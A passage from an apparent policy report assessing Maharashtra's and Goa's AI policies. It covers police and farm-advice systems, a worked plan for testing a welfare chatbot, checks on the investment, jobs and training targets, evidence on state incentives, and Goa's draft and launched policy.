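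The police have also acquired other systems with overlapping jobs. A platform from the Beed district police, which covers a case from the first complaint to the trial, passed a state evaluation in July 2026, according to *DeepEye AI* (Gajbhiye, 2026). *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that in November Fadnavis announced the development of Tapas Sarathi, a system to link the whole investigation, from the first report to the chargesheet. Before paying to run all of them, the home department should test each on the same set of closed cases and publish the comparison.

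MARVEL also builds models that predict crime trends for officers to interpret, according to NITI Aayog's *‘MARVEL’ Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction to Maharashtra’s Law Enforcement*. These predictions are harder to check than a drafted letter because police records reflect where police have looked for crime as well as where it happened. If a prediction sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, they can find more offences there, which then seem to confirm the prediction.

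### Farm advice

MahaVISTAAR-AI, the agriculture department's advice service, also covers market prices, Swarnim Pradesh reported in October. Maharashtra's 2025 farming policy provided about Rs 500 crore for its first three years, but there is no separate public budget figure for this service. There is also no published measure of the service's accuracy or its effect on farmers' incomes.

A farmer can check a quoted market price the same day, but a mistake in advice on pests or sowing may not show until harvest, when it is hard to tell bad advice from bad weather. The department could introduce new advice in some villages a season before others and compare their yields and pesticide spending. At a national AI summit this year, Fadnavis called for AI based on trusted data, ethical governance and public accountability, according to Digital India's *AI Must Be Built on Trusted Data, Ethical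 Governance and Public Accountability* (2026). Publishing the comparison would be a fair way to meet that standard.

### What critics ask and how the government replies

Deshpande and Anam of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticise a tool for screening migrants. They object that people assume such tools are accurate without independent evaluation or regulatory oversight. They also ask how someone wrongly identified could challenge the result, and whether documents and witnesses would outweigh it. A mistake could lead to detention for a person suspected of being in the country illegally.

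The government's general position is that people remain in charge. "AI will not replace human judgment," Sujata Saunik said as chief secretary, in an article by The Better India. Nagpur Today (2025) quotes Fadnavis calling "ethical and responsible AI for public good" the state's core motto. These remarks were not made in reply to Deshpande and Anam and do not resolve the points they raise. A tired officer may accept the system's output, so human judgment protects people only if the officer has the time and evidence to disagree. It also does not give the person affected by the decision a way to appeal.

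Police forces still have reasons to want these tools. SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India* notes that Indian police are overworked and understaffed, with a growing backlog of unsolved cases. A ban would leave those problems in place, while testing and a right of appeal would still allow police to use software that works.

In June, legislators asked similar questions about the use of facial recognition on them in the legislature building. Aditya Thackeray, of the opposition, asked who had consented to it, where the data was and which company held it. Another opposition member, Aslam Shaikh, pointed out that legislators had never registered their biometrics. Kadam answered that the Speaker, not the state government, controls the building, and that the system appeared to use photographs the legislature already had, Free Press Journal reported. The use of existing photographs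 somewhat supports Shaikh's wider worry, because the state has photographs of nearly everyone. Members of the ruling parties also asked for an AI framework, and the promised committee was the government's main concession.

### Was Maharashtra first?

Tamil Nadu's Safe and Ethical AI Policy of 2020, which Ujiyari lists, was a separate document written for the government's own use of AI. Its TAM-DEF framework covers transparency and audit, accountability, misuse, the digital divide, ethics, and fairness, and its DEEP-MAX scorecard is for rating an AI system before the public uses it. Shelar overlooks this policy in claiming that Maharashtra would have the first separate framework for ethical AI.

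So the claim is wrong on its ordinary meaning. Tamil Nadu had a framework about six years earlier and has published it, while Maharashtra has yet to publish its own. Rajasthan's 2026 policy, a broader policy like Maharashtra's, also includes an ethical and responsible AI framework, according to IMPRI's *Rajasthan AI/ML Policy 2026*. Tamil Nadu's policy doesn't show that its officials routinely score their systems, but a Maharashtra department that needs a checklist now could use Tamil Nadu's.

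### The national guidelines

The India AI Governance Guidelines combine principles and existing law with technical safeguards, which the Press Information Bureau calls a "principle-based, techno-legal approach". The seven principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Under the guidelines, organisations should assess risks, be open about how their systems work, keep people in control and give users a way to complain.

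The guidelines do not bind states. Article 256 of the Constitution requires states to comply with laws made by Parliament, and the guidelines are not a law. A Maharashtra department can ignore them without penalty, though it must still obey the data protection law and the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The state could make them binding on its departments by issuing a government resolution, or on suppliers by writing them into contracts.

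A national coordinating group, AIGEG, is responsible for sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Such a list would help a small department that has no specialists. But the group doesn't include the Data Protection Board or other regulators, so it lacks some of the people who would know most about complaints.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), could provide an outside check instead. It has a strategy framework that covers auditing government AI systems against responsible-AI principles. The CAG audits state governments as well as the central one, so its staff could examine a Maharashtra system whatever the readiness audit ends up covering.

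### A welfare chatbot, from purchase to yearly check

Suppose a department wants a chatbot to answer questions on WhatsApp and by phone about welfare benefits such as Ladki Bahin, the state's monthly payment to women aged 21 to 65 whose family income is at most Rs 2.5 lakh a year. A woman writes that her husband earns Rs 2.4 lakh and she earns Rs 20,000. Their combined income is Rs 2.6 lakh, so the family is over the limit. A chatbot that considers only her own income would get this wrong, even if its Marathi were perfect.

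Before buying the chatbot, the department should first restrict it to explaining the rules, so that it never decides a claim. Field staff then write about 500 realistic questions, including misspelled and incomplete ones, and a second official checks the answers against the current Government Resolutions. The department keeps the questions secret and tests every bidder's product on them. If a product answers 25 of the 500 questions wrongly, its error rate is 5%, give or take two percentage points.

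An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one language. If only 50 of the questions are in Bhili and the chatbot gets five wrong, the true error rate could be between about 3% and 22%. The department needs at least 200 questions in each language it plans to offer, and it should send speakers of any language with fewer straight to a person. It should also keep a separate count of answers that tell eligible people they don't qualify, since those people may never apply.

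The contract should give the department the conversation records, a fixed price beyond the first year, and notice before the supplier changes the model. Each change needs a new test, because a model that is better overall may still get a question wrong that the previous one answered correctly.

The department first launches the chatbot in one or two districts. The chatbot identifies itself as a machine, gives the date of the rule it relies on and provides a phone number for reaching a person. Each week, staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations. When they find a serious mistake, they contact the people who received that answer. Someone must also have the authority to switch the chatbot off without waiting for a committee.

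Even a small error rate can affect many people. With 100,000 conversations a month, a 5% error rate means 5,000 wrong answers. If a fifth of those turn away someone eligible, 1,000 people a month may miss a benefit. At Rs 3 a minute, the rate in the tuberculosis trial, 100,000 four-minute calls would cost Rs 12 lakh a month. Two full-time reviewers at Rs 50,000 a month each would add Rs 1 lakh, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out.

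Each year, the department updates the questions to reflect rule changes, repeats the test in every language and publishes the error rates. It also looks at who gave up halfway, how many complaints it upheld, and whether people who used the chatbot applied successfully. If the error rate has risen, the department fixes or withdraws the chatbot.

| Check | Stage | Who requires it now |
|---|---|---|
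| Spending approval and purchase procedure | Before purchase | Ordinary government purchase rules |
| Security and lawful use of personal data | Every stage | Central data protection law, with most duties from May 2027 |
| Accuracy in each language | Before purchase and each year | No known requirement |
| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | Launch | No known requirement |
| A human contact and a way to complain | Launch | National guidelines recommend it |
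| Weekly review of conversations | After launch | No known requirement |
| Staff, data and systems | Each year | Probably the AI policy's readiness audit; criteria unpublished |
| Publication of error rates | Each year | No known requirement |

The readiness audit is the only item in the table that comes from Maharashtra's AI policy, and it applies to the department, not necessarily to the chatbot. The Government of Goa's draft *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026) instead sorts individual systems by risk. Until Maharashtra publishes its framework, a department can make the other checks binding by making them conditions of the tender, which a supplier must accept to win the contract.

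## How to check the investment, jobs and training targets

Maharashtra's government has set three targets to reach by 2031: more than Rs 10,000 crore of investment, more than 150,000 jobs, and AI training for 200,000 people. The April statement, as The Hitavada reports it, does not define an AI investment, an AI job or a trained person, or give a baseline for any of them. No progress figure was known in early December 2026.

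Some reports misstate the jobs target, which is 1.5 lakh (150,000). Dropping the decimal point turns it into 15 lakh (1.5 million), a mistake Kaur (2026) made in *1.5 Million Jobs & Startup Boost by 2031*, four days after the cabinet meeting. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra AI Policy To Create 1.5 Lakh Jobs By 2031* (2026) has the right number, but its web address drops the decimal point, which may have helped spread the error. On the day of a speech by Fadnavis, a low-quality web page, *Maharashtra Unveils Ambitious AI Policy* (2026), gave the figure as 125 lakh (12.5 million). News On AIR (2026) reported that he said "around 1.5 lakh".

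Dividing the investment target by each mistaken jobs figure is enough to rule out both. With 1.5 million jobs, investment would be about Rs 67,000 per job, roughly the price of a good laptop. With 12.5 million, it would be Rs 8,000 per job, and about one in ten of the state's residents would have to hold one of these jobs.

### Three workable tests

The definitions below are suggestions. An auditor, legislator or journalist could apply most of them with records that already exist.

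| Target | What would count | Baseline | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rs 10,000 crore of investment | Money a company has spent on AI assets in Maharashtra, on an approved project, after the policy's start date | The same company's average yearly spending in the three years before | Accountant-certified invoices, checked against company accounts |
| 150,000 jobs | Full-time jobs in Maharashtra that someone has held for at least a year | The company's payroll on the day it applied | Provident fund records |
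| 200,000 people trained | Different people who passed a practical test | Zero on the start date, leaving out earlier programmes | A register of learners, with a follow-up after six months |

The Technical Committee monitors approved projects, so it is the natural body to collect the first two sets of records. The Executive Committee could publish the totals after its quarterly reviews, although Free Press Journal mentions no duty to publish.

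Outsiders can check investment against the annual accounts that companies file with the central Ministry of Corporate Affairs. Those accounts usually cover the whole country, so a company with offices in Pune and Bengaluru would need to separate its investment in each city. The government's Annual Survey of Industries won't help much, because it covers factories and most AI firms work in offices.

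### Signed agreements and data centres

Counting agreements is the easiest way to overstate investment. In October 2026 Maharashtra signed 67 agreements worth Rs 8.57 lakh crore, or 86 times the AI policy's target, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra's ₹8.6 trn litmus test* (2026). One proposal, from Akshat Greentech, is worth around Rs 1 lakh crore and covers data centres, IT-enabled services and semiconductor projects in Navi Mumbai and Pune. If officials classed a tenth of it as AI, they could declare the target met before construction began.

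Fadnavis has said that about 55% of the state's agreements turn into investment, compared with 35% nationally, and that the figure is more than 75% for agreements from the 2025 World Economic Forum meeting in Davos. These are the best available figures for how much of Maharashtra's previously promised investment has been made, but Fadnavis has the most to gain from a high number. It is also unclear whether the 55% refers to the number of agreements or their value.

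The 75% figure for Davos looks too high to be the share of pledged money actually spent. Maharashtra signed agreements there worth about Rs 15.7 lakh crore, and 75% of that is Rs 11.8 lakh crore, nearly a quarter of the state's yearly output. Large plants take years to build, so the figure probably includes projects that have only received land or begun construction. If 55% of the value of signed agreements became investment, the state would need about Rs 18,200 crore of AI agreements to get Rs 10,000 crore. At the national rate, it would need Rs 28,600 crore.

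Difficulty acquiring land is one reason agreements fail. Fadnavis told officials in August to speed up the acquisition of about 66,000 acres for industrial projects, and farmers near Bhiwandi, north-east of Mumbai, are among those resisting. The October agreements are separate from those projects but will also need land. Business Standard reports that investors also want cheaper power and point to lower tariffs in neighbouring Chhattisgarh.

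Data centres are the other likely source of inflated figures. Maharashtra has 60% of India's data-centre capacity, according to Fadnavis in *Everyone needs to adopt AI the way smartphones were adopted*. Much of that capacity stores bank records, company email and video, and the industry was growing around Mumbai long before the AI policy, partly because undersea internet cables land there. A fair rule would count investment in proportion to the share of a site's power that serves AI chips. If a data centre costs Rs 5,000 crore and uses 20% of its power for AI chips, Rs 1,000 crore would count. Without this rule, two such data centres would meet the target for the whole state.

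### What makes a job count

The target in the statement is "employment opportunities", which is a looser term than "jobs" and could include unfilled vacancies or three-month contracts. Free Press Journal calls them "AI-related" jobs, which could cover engineers who train models, clerks who use chatbots, or security guards at data centres.

Provident fund records are the best check on individual companies. Indian employers with 20 or more workers generally have to pay into this retirement scheme every month, so the records show who was on the payroll and for how long. They miss most very small startups, and contract workers may appear under the contractor's name. A company may also register staff who work in another state at a head office in Mumbai, so the department should ask where employees work.

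Indirect jobs need to be reported separately. If officials assume that every AI job supports two more in construction, catering and transport, they can report 50,000 AI jobs as 150,000 jobs with no further hiring. Relabelled jobs are harder to spot. If a software company changes the job title of 500 programmers to "AI engineer", a count by job title would show 500 new AI jobs. Comparing total payroll before and after avoids this error.

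For the state as a whole, the main source is the Periodic Labour Force Survey, a national household survey of work. Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used it in *India's Jobs in Transition* to track occupations, and found that India gained about 2.4 million waged software, database and network professionals from 2018 to 2025, or roughly 343,000 a year. If Maharashtra's share of these gains matched its 14% share of national output, the state gained about 48,000 a year. At that pace, it would add 240,000 such jobs in five years, well above the target, even without an AI policy.

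So growth in the state's technology jobs would be poor evidence that the policy worked. The survey also has no category for AI jobs, and its estimates are less reliable for a single occupation in one state. The statistics office changed its sampling and data collection in 2025, as Ahmed and colleagues note, so 2025 is a safer baseline than any earlier year.

### Rs 6.67 lakh per job

The AI policy's targets imply Rs 6.67 lakh of investment per job (Rs 10,000 crore divided by 150,000 jobs). On 16 June, seven weeks after the AI policy, the cabinet approved an Unmanned Systems Policy for drones, robotic ground vehicles and unmanned boats. The same department is in charge of both policies. Prokerala's *Maha govt unveils Unmanned Systems Policy, targets Rs 25,000 crore investment* (2026) gives the second policy's targets as Rs 25,000 crore and more than 100,000 direct and indirect jobs. That implies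 at most Rs 25 lakh per job.

| Targets or agreements | Investment per job | Jobs that Rs 10,000 crore would create at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Rs 6.67 lakh | 150,000 |
| Unmanned Systems Policy | Rs 25 lakh | 40,000 |
| Davos agreements of 2025 | About Rs 1 crore | 10,000 |
| Agreements of October 2026 | About Rs 2.9 crore | 3,400 |

The gap between the two policies exists partly because drone makers need factories, test ranges and repair shops, while an AI engineer can work with a desk, a laptop and rented computing. A desk and its equipment in a newly fitted office might cost Rs 4 lakh, so Rs 6.67 lakh is believable for office work.

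The two policies also count jobs differently, but adjusting for this widens the gap. The drone policy includes indirect jobs, and if half of its 100,000 jobs are indirect, the investment per direct job is Rs 50 lakh. The AI policy may count jobs in places that will receive little of the Rs 10,000 crore, such as small firms that adopt AI or startups in incubators. Officials may also have chosen two round numbers separately, without dividing one by the other.

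Maharashtra could easily exceed its investment target while missing its jobs target by a wide margin. Suppose half of the Rs 10,000 crore goes into data centres and similar projects that create jobs at the October rate. That half would create about 1,700 jobs. To meet the target, the other Rs 5,000 crore would have to create more than 148,000, or one for every Rs 3.4 lakh invested. The policy's largest incentives, the capital and electricity subsidies, reward companies for buying machines and using power.

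Some projects could also be counted twice. A company that writes navigation software for drones could fit both policies, so the department should assign each project to only one. Fadnavis seems aware that investment alone doesn't guarantee jobs. In July he told the industry department to draft policies for sectors that employ many people and to survey the state's MSMEs, according to Prokerala's *Maha CM orders job‑focused industrial policies, MSME survey* (2026). Adding a few questions about AI use and staff numbers to that survey would give the state the baseline for small firms that it now lacks.

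### Training and MCAT

The policy's main new training body is MCAT, a planned joint venture between industry and academic institutions. The Hitavada expands the name as the Maharashtra Centre for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Training. By early December 2026, MCAT had no reported site, partner, budget, course list or opening date.

MCAT could not train 200,000 people over five years, or 40,000 a year, in its own classrooms. If courses lasted three months and each room took two batches of 40 learners a day, one room could train 320 people a year, and the centre would need 125 rooms. It will probably have to set courses and tests for colleges and online providers to deliver, in which case the quality of the tests matters more than the building.

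Other schemes could fill much of the training target. The state is training 10,000 women in AI with Microsoft. Its agreement with Supervity AI, a company that plans a centre in Mumbai, includes training up to 25,000 AI engineers "over time", an eighth of the target, according to Entrepreneur India's *Maharashtra Government and Supervity AI Sign MoU to Establish AI GCC Hub*. In August Fadnavis opened an AI centre with Nvidia technology at Ramdeobaba University in Nagpur, but no known announcement connects it to MCAT. The department should decide now which of these programmes count towards the target, and count anyone who appears in two of them only once.

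A training certificate can mean a two-hour webinar or a six-month course, so the state could report three levels separately: people who have heard an introduction, people who can use AI tools in their own job, and people who can build and test an AI system. To reach the second level, an accountant might have to find the errors in an AI-written tax summary. To reach the third, a learner might have to adapt a speech model and measure its error rate. The drone policy's target of at least 5,000 certified remote pilots is clearer because aviation rules already define what a remote pilot must know, while AI has no equivalent licence.

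Even good training doesn't always lead to work. Uttar Pradesh has trained more than 1.7 million young people since 2017, and over 700,000 got jobs through campus placements, according to Hindustan Times' *India's skills will protect jobs from AI* (2026). That is about 41%, though some of the others may have found work on their own. At that placement rate, about 82,000 of Maharashtra's 200,000 trainees would get jobs, and adding them to the jobs target would count them twice.

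There is demand for AI training. *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 651 respondents at Indian IT firms and found that only 4% of firms had trained more than half their staff in AI skills. The firms blamed the cost, a shortage of good trainers and their own lack of readiness. Maharashtra might get closer to its training target by first training 500 trainers than by enrolling 50,000 students.

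### Where the 70% figure comes from

Fadnavis's remark in April that AI will reshape about 70% of jobs is not based on any known study, and he has since given different figures. Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra Launches 'Tech-Wari 2.0' For Citizen-Centric Governance* (2026) reports that on 4 May he said the nature of jobs could change by 80–90% over the next 1,000 days. In August he said 75%, again within 1,000 days, and attributed the figure to a conversation with an unnamed "big tech expert", according to The Pioneer's *AI, semiconductors will shape future of this century* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Won’t Replace Most Jobs, But It Will Redefine Them* also reports the 75% figure. Both accounts say that he expects jobs to change and that he did not say they would disappear.

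A table from the EGROW Foundation, an Indian research group, gives a similar figure. It lists "up to 69 percent of jobs" as potentially at risk of automation and credits the World Bank and McKinsey. The World Bank was already using 69% for India in 2016, before generative AI existed, to describe the share of jobs that machines might technically be able to do. Fadnavis may have had this figure in mind, but nothing links his remark to it. The same table gives the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI affects about 40% of jobs worldwide.

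A study from the Great Lakes Institute of Management also gets a figure near 40% for India, using a different method. *AI Impact on Jobs* (2026), from the Marathi outlet Pudhari News, reported in October that the study found about 197 million Indian jobs involve routine tasks. That is 39% of a labour force of about 500 million. The headline describes all these jobs as in danger, but the count doesn't support that, because a job that involves routine tasks can also include other work.

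The effects observed up to the start of 2026 are more modest. In the survey by Mishra and colleagues, 65% of firms reported less hiring after they adopted AI, and 24% reported more. Entry-level jobs fared worst, with 55% of firms reporting fewer such positions over two years and 35% reporting more. More firms reported growth in mid-level jobs (42%) than a decline (25%). Total employment in the sector was still growing.

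OpenAI supported the study and helped to conceive it, so a reassuring result deserves some caution. The survey asked mainly about the direction of change, not its size. A large firm that stops hiring graduates also counts the same as a small one. The fieldwork ended in January 2026, and the authors accept that their conclusions may need revisiting if AI use expands dramatically.

Ahmed and colleagues ranked occupations across the whole labour market by how much of the work current AI tools could do, then compared employment in 2018 and 2025. The share of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 0.6 percentage points, while the share in the least exposed fifth rose by between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The share in occupations between about the 40th and 80th percentiles of exposure hardly changed. Maharashtra is among the more exposed states because it has more office and professional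 work. Exposure does not measure whether AI will help these workers or replace them, and 2025 is too early to settle the question.

NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, argues in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) that India's choices now will determine whether its technology sector loses jobs by 2031 or creates new ones. For Maharashtra's target, the weakness in entry-level hiring matters most, because the policy would send 200,000 mostly young trainees into the part of the job market where firms are already cutting back.

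### What the policy adds

Additionality is the part of the investment or job growth that would not have happened without the policy. Suppose ten companies each invest Rs 100 crore in Maharashtra and each receives the maximum 20% capital subsidy. Without the subsidy, eight would have built the same offices in Pune because their engineers live there, one would have chosen Hyderabad, and one would not have invested in India at all.

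- **Investment in the official count:** Rs 1,000 crore.
- **Additional investment for Maharashtra:** Rs 200 crore, from the last two companies.
- **Additional investment for India:** Rs 100 crore, from the last company.
- **Cost of the subsidy:** Rs 200 crore.

Maharashtra has paid one rupee for each extra rupee of private investment, although the official figures would suggest 20 paise. Nobody can observe what the ten companies would have done without the subsidy, and every applicant has a reason to say it was decisive. Useful evidence would include board papers from before the application, a competing offer from another state, or a signed lease showing that the company had already chosen its site.

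### Whether incentives create investment or move it

Economists get around this problem by looking for places where eligibility changed for reasons unrelated to the companies' own plans.

*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) examines British grants for investment in poorer areas. European Union rules changed which areas qualified and how large the grants could be. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money without expanding.

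The strongest evidence that incentives move activity from one state to another comes from the United States. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson (2009) compared states that introduced research and development tax credits at different times. The credits raised research spending in the states that offered them, but nearly all of the increase came from other states, so the net national effect was close to zero.

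In 2003 India's central government gave new and expanding factories in Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand, two northern hill states, tax exemptions and a 15% capital subsidy of up to Rs 30 lakh. In *Location-based tax incentives*, Chaurey (2017) compared firms there with firms elsewhere, before and after the change. Chaurey found that employment, output, fixed capital and the number of factories rose substantially, and found no evidence that factories had relocated from other places.

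In the 1990s the central government gave tax holidays to factories in districts that scored below a cut-off on an index of development. In *Place-based preferential tax policy and industrial development*, Hasan, Jiang and Rafols (2021) compared districts just above and just below the cut-off. Eligible districts gained firms and jobs, mainly in light manufacturing and in the better-off eligible districts, but some of the gain appears to have come at the expense of neighbouring districts.

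*"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed 30 studies, mostly American, and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. If that range held for Maharashtra, 3,000 to 37,500 of the 150,000 targeted jobs would result from the incentives. The maximum capital subsidy of Rs 2,000 crore would then cost between Rs 5.3 lakh and Rs 67 lakh for each of those jobs, compared with Rs 1.3 lakh if all 150,000 are counted.

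Maharashtra's package is generous by American standards, so it may change more decisions, especially for a data centre that receives both the capital and the electricity subsidy. But the Indian studies cover factories, which are hard to move once built, while a software team can move from Bengaluru to Pune in a few months. AI firms may therefore relocate more than the hill-state factories did.

### What other states offer

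States pay for different things, and the differences matter more than the totals.

| State | Main offer | Stated scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra | Up to 20% of fixed capital, with cheaper electricity | Rs 10,000 crore of outside investment sought |
| Karnataka | Support with rent, recruitment and other running costs, mainly outside Bengaluru (IT policy of 2025) | About Rs 445 crore of state money over five years |
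| Telangana | A planned AI City near Hyderabad and the TGDeX data exchange | 200 acres |
| Tamil Nadu | A share of salaries at new capability centres (announced in 2024) | 30% in the first year, 20% in the second, 10% in the third |
| Chhattisgarh | An AI mission for startups and public services | Rs 500 crore and over 300 startups |

Tamil Nadu's salary subsidy applies to jobs that pay more than Rs 1 lakh a month. At its rates, a company that hires 100 engineers at Rs 25 lakh a year each and spends Rs 1 crore on their equipment would get up to Rs 15 crore over three years, before any ceiling. A 20% capital subsidy in Maharashtra would give the same company Rs 20 lakh. For a data centre with 50 staff and Rs 1,000 crore of machines, Maharashtra's offer is far better. A state that mainly wanted jobs would choose a method closer to Tamil Nadu's. Tamil Nadu has changed government since it announced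 the subsidy, so a company should confirm that it still applies.

Karnataka's approach makes sense for a state that already has India's largest technology cluster. Companies come to Bengaluru without a subsidy, and the state pays them to consider Mysuru or Hubballi. Maharashtra has a similar imbalance, with Mumbai and Pune ahead of the rest of the state, but the reported terms of its AI policy offer no extra incentive for locating in a poorer district.

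Chhattisgarh's cabinet approved its Rs 500 crore AI mission in August, according to Hindustan Times' *Chhattisgarh cabinet clears ₹500 crore AI Mission; to support over 300 startups* (2026). If all the money went to 300 startups, each would get Rs 1.67 crore, but some of it will presumably pay for other things. Maharashtra's grants go up to Rs 1 crore for most startups and Rs 1.25 crore for those led by women. Chhattisgarh cannot match Mumbai's engineers or investors, but its cheaper power could attract data centres that don't need to be near their users.

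### Should states compete?

Competition can make states better at providing things that help both companies and residents, such as quick permits, reliable power and good colleges. It also lets states try different methods and copy what works. Incentives can send investment to places with high unemployment, where a new job is worth more than in a city short of workers. States also compete with places abroad, so if Maharashtra's subsidy brings in a research centre that would otherwise have gone to Singapore, India gains as well.

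The argument against these incentives is that states mostly bid for companies already determined to be in India. When Pune and Hyderabad raise their offers for the same office, the company collects more money for an office India would get anyway. Poorer states can least afford to compete. Ministers also announce the investment now and leave later governments to pay a ten-year electricity subsidy.

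The case against subsidies looks stronger for AI offices, because the work can move easily and the five states in the table want the same firms. It is weaker for training, language data and better power supply, which keep their value if a company leaves. States can also agree to limit the damage from competing. In 2019, after years of paying companies to move jobs across the state line within greater Kansas City, Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop. Maharashtra could start on its own by refusing the capital subsidy to any company that closes an office in another Indian state to open one in Pune.

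## Goa's policy from the April draft to the October launch

Goa could not afford to compete with Maharashtra on subsidies. A 20% capital subsidy on one Rs 1,000 crore data centre would cost Rs 200 crore, and Goa's reported budget for its whole AI policy is about Rs 250 crore over three years. The state plans to spend on training, a language model for Konkani (Goa's official language), research centres and help for small firms. It launched the policy in October 2026, but no final text had been found by early December, so most of what is known about the programmes comes from the April draft.

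### How the state made the policy

The policy grew out of a roadmap, the Goa AI Mission 2027. Chief Minister Pramod Sawant and the IT minister, Rohan Khaunte, asked outsiders to help draft it, according to Millennium Post's *From beaches to bots*. In March 2026 a resolution before the state assembly called for a policy on AI and "deep tech" (products based on new science or engineering), with jobs for young Goans among its aims (Goa Legislative Assembly, *Comprehensive Goa State Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Tech Policy*, 2026).

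Khaunte promised the assembly that the government would notify an AI and deep-tech policy within 100 days, ThePrint reported. Notifying a policy means publishing it formally, normally in the official gazette. Counting from 13 March, the deadline was 21 June. The policy launched four months later, and "deep tech" was no longer in its name.

Officials first collected at least 57 suggestions from industry bodies, trade groups and educational institutions, according to The Goan. Many were for more training and for commitments with set dates. Company representatives also wanted better infrastructure, access to funding and a defined process for government to adopt AI tools. On 7 April the IT department discussed a revised draft with the Goa Technology Association, according to Goa Plus News' *Goa advances AI Mission under Rohan Khaunte as policy draft takes shape* (2026).

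Khaunte released the draft on 29 April, the day Maharashtra's cabinet approved its own policy, and outlined it in PSU Watch's *Goa Govt unveils draft AI policy*. In a notice dated 30 April, the Government of Goa (2026) gave the public 15 days from 4 May to comment. The notice lists four pillars, including "Capital and Investment Promotion", but the draft has six, none with that name. The Government of Goa's portal offered the 43-page draft as a 311 MB download, which is large for a fisherman or shack owner with only a phone.

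Fifteen days is also short by the standard of the draft itself, which prescribes 45 to 60 days of public consultation for three later documents, including an ethics framework.

There are no known published responses from the May consultation and no known government reply. The closest document is a short summary of the draft by the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the public comments changed the policy. The government could still publish the comments, along with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

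Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026) dates the launch to 22 October, four days before the Hindustan Times report. That was the first day of the Goa AI Tech Conclave, a two-day conference announced in a Marathi report by Tarun Bharat (2026), so Khaunte presumably unveiled the policy there.

### Whether the policy is in force

No cabinet approval or gazette notification of the final policy was publicly known in early December. The cabinet approval mentioned in the draft was for the AI Mission 2027. The cabinet met on 10 October, 12 days before the launch. The summary in The Navhind Times' *Cabinet clears Mirabag project shift, 100 comunidade posts* (2026) gives only examples from a longer list of decisions, including a water project, administrative posts and a tourism master plan, so the AI policy could also have been on the list.

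The state portal still listed the policy as a draft in May. The Government of Goa's *Maintenance of Centralized Repository of Regulatory Instruments and Periodic Regulatory Review* (2026), an order of 24 August, names the portal as the central place for policies and notifications and calls for it to be kept up to date. A notified policy should therefore appear there with a date and number.

Under the draft, the policy lasts three years from notification, and within six months of notification the IT department must publish a State AI Action Plan with detailed targets and a budget for each programme. If the government notified the policy on launch day, the plan is due by 22 April 2027. If it hasn't notified the policy, neither period has begun.

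Notifying the policy would not in itself release any money. Under the draft, the finance department issues separate orders for the spending, and the competent financial authority must approve every grant or incentive.

### What seems to have changed

Business Standard's brief article is the only known account of the launched policy with figures. The table compares it with the draft.

| Subject | April draft | Launched policy, as reported |
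|---|---|---|
| Budget | No total | About Rs 250 crore over three years, with Rs 50 crore in the first |
| Small firms | Free diagnosis, then 25% of capital cost up to Rs 10 lakh; 200 firms a year | Free readiness assessment, subsidised advice, mentoring and data-protection guidance; up to 600 firms |
| Certified people | 50,000 by 2030 | 50,000 by 2030 |
| Women and young people among them | At least 20% "women and youth" | At least 25% women, and 30% under 30 |
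| Schools | AI as a compulsory subject in classes VI–XII from 2027–28; labs in 50 government schools | AI training from 2027–28; labs in up to 50 government schools |

The budget is the clearest improvement on the April draft, which gives amounts for a few items, such as the research centres, and leaves the rest until notification. The reported Rs 250 crore is about Rs 1,600 for each of Goa's roughly 1.6 million residents. Maharashtra's contribution to its venture fund, half of the total, is also Rs 250 crore, but that is only about Rs 20 per resident. Goa's commitment is large for a state of its size, although Maharashtra will spend more than its share of the fund if it pays the subsidies it has promised.

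Goa will find it hard to spend the first Rs 50 crore on time, because the October launch left little more than five months before the financial year ends in March 2027. The other Rs 200 crore is for the following two years, when the state would have to spend an average of Rs 100 crore a year, twice the first year's amount.

The new shares for women and young people also fix a weakness in the draft, because the state could have met the draft's 20% entirely with young men. Under the launched policy, at least 12,500 of the 50,000 must be women.

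It is unclear whether the final policy kept the small-firm subsidy. Business Standard mentions subsidised advice but no payment towards equipment or software. The government may have dropped the payment, or the short article may have left it out. The figure of 600 firms matches the draft's 200 a year over three years.

### The draft's main programmes

The April draft provides for about 100 GPUs through partnerships with C-DAC (the central government's computing research agency), the national AI supercomputer AIRAWAT and approved cloud companies. It rules out buying the chips, to avoid maintaining them and owning outdated machines. At Rs 140 an hour, the lowest national bid for an H100 GPU, reserving 100 GPUs for a year would cost about Rs 12 crore. At 70% use, they would supply around 613,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 16 projects of the average size the IndiaAI Mission has approved.

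That is a sensible scale for Goa, but the draft schedules the service for its last phase, April 2028 to March 2029. A startup that needs GPUs in 2027 would be better off applying to the national pool.

Goa plans an open-source Konkani language model under an agreement with Bhashini, the national language programme. Other partners include Goa University and the Thomas Stephens Konknni Kendr, a Konkani research institute. The draft sets a deadline of March 2028 for using the model in government services. The 2011 census counted about 2.3 million Konkani speakers in India, so companies have little commercial reason to build a good model for the language.

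The developers can build on existing translation systems. The draft points to IndicTrans2, a model from AI4Bharat at IIT Madras that already covers Konkani, and to two systems from IIT Kanpur. In July the central IT ministry and the state held a workshop in Panaji, Goa's capital, with a special focus on Konkani, according to IANS's *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure* (2026).

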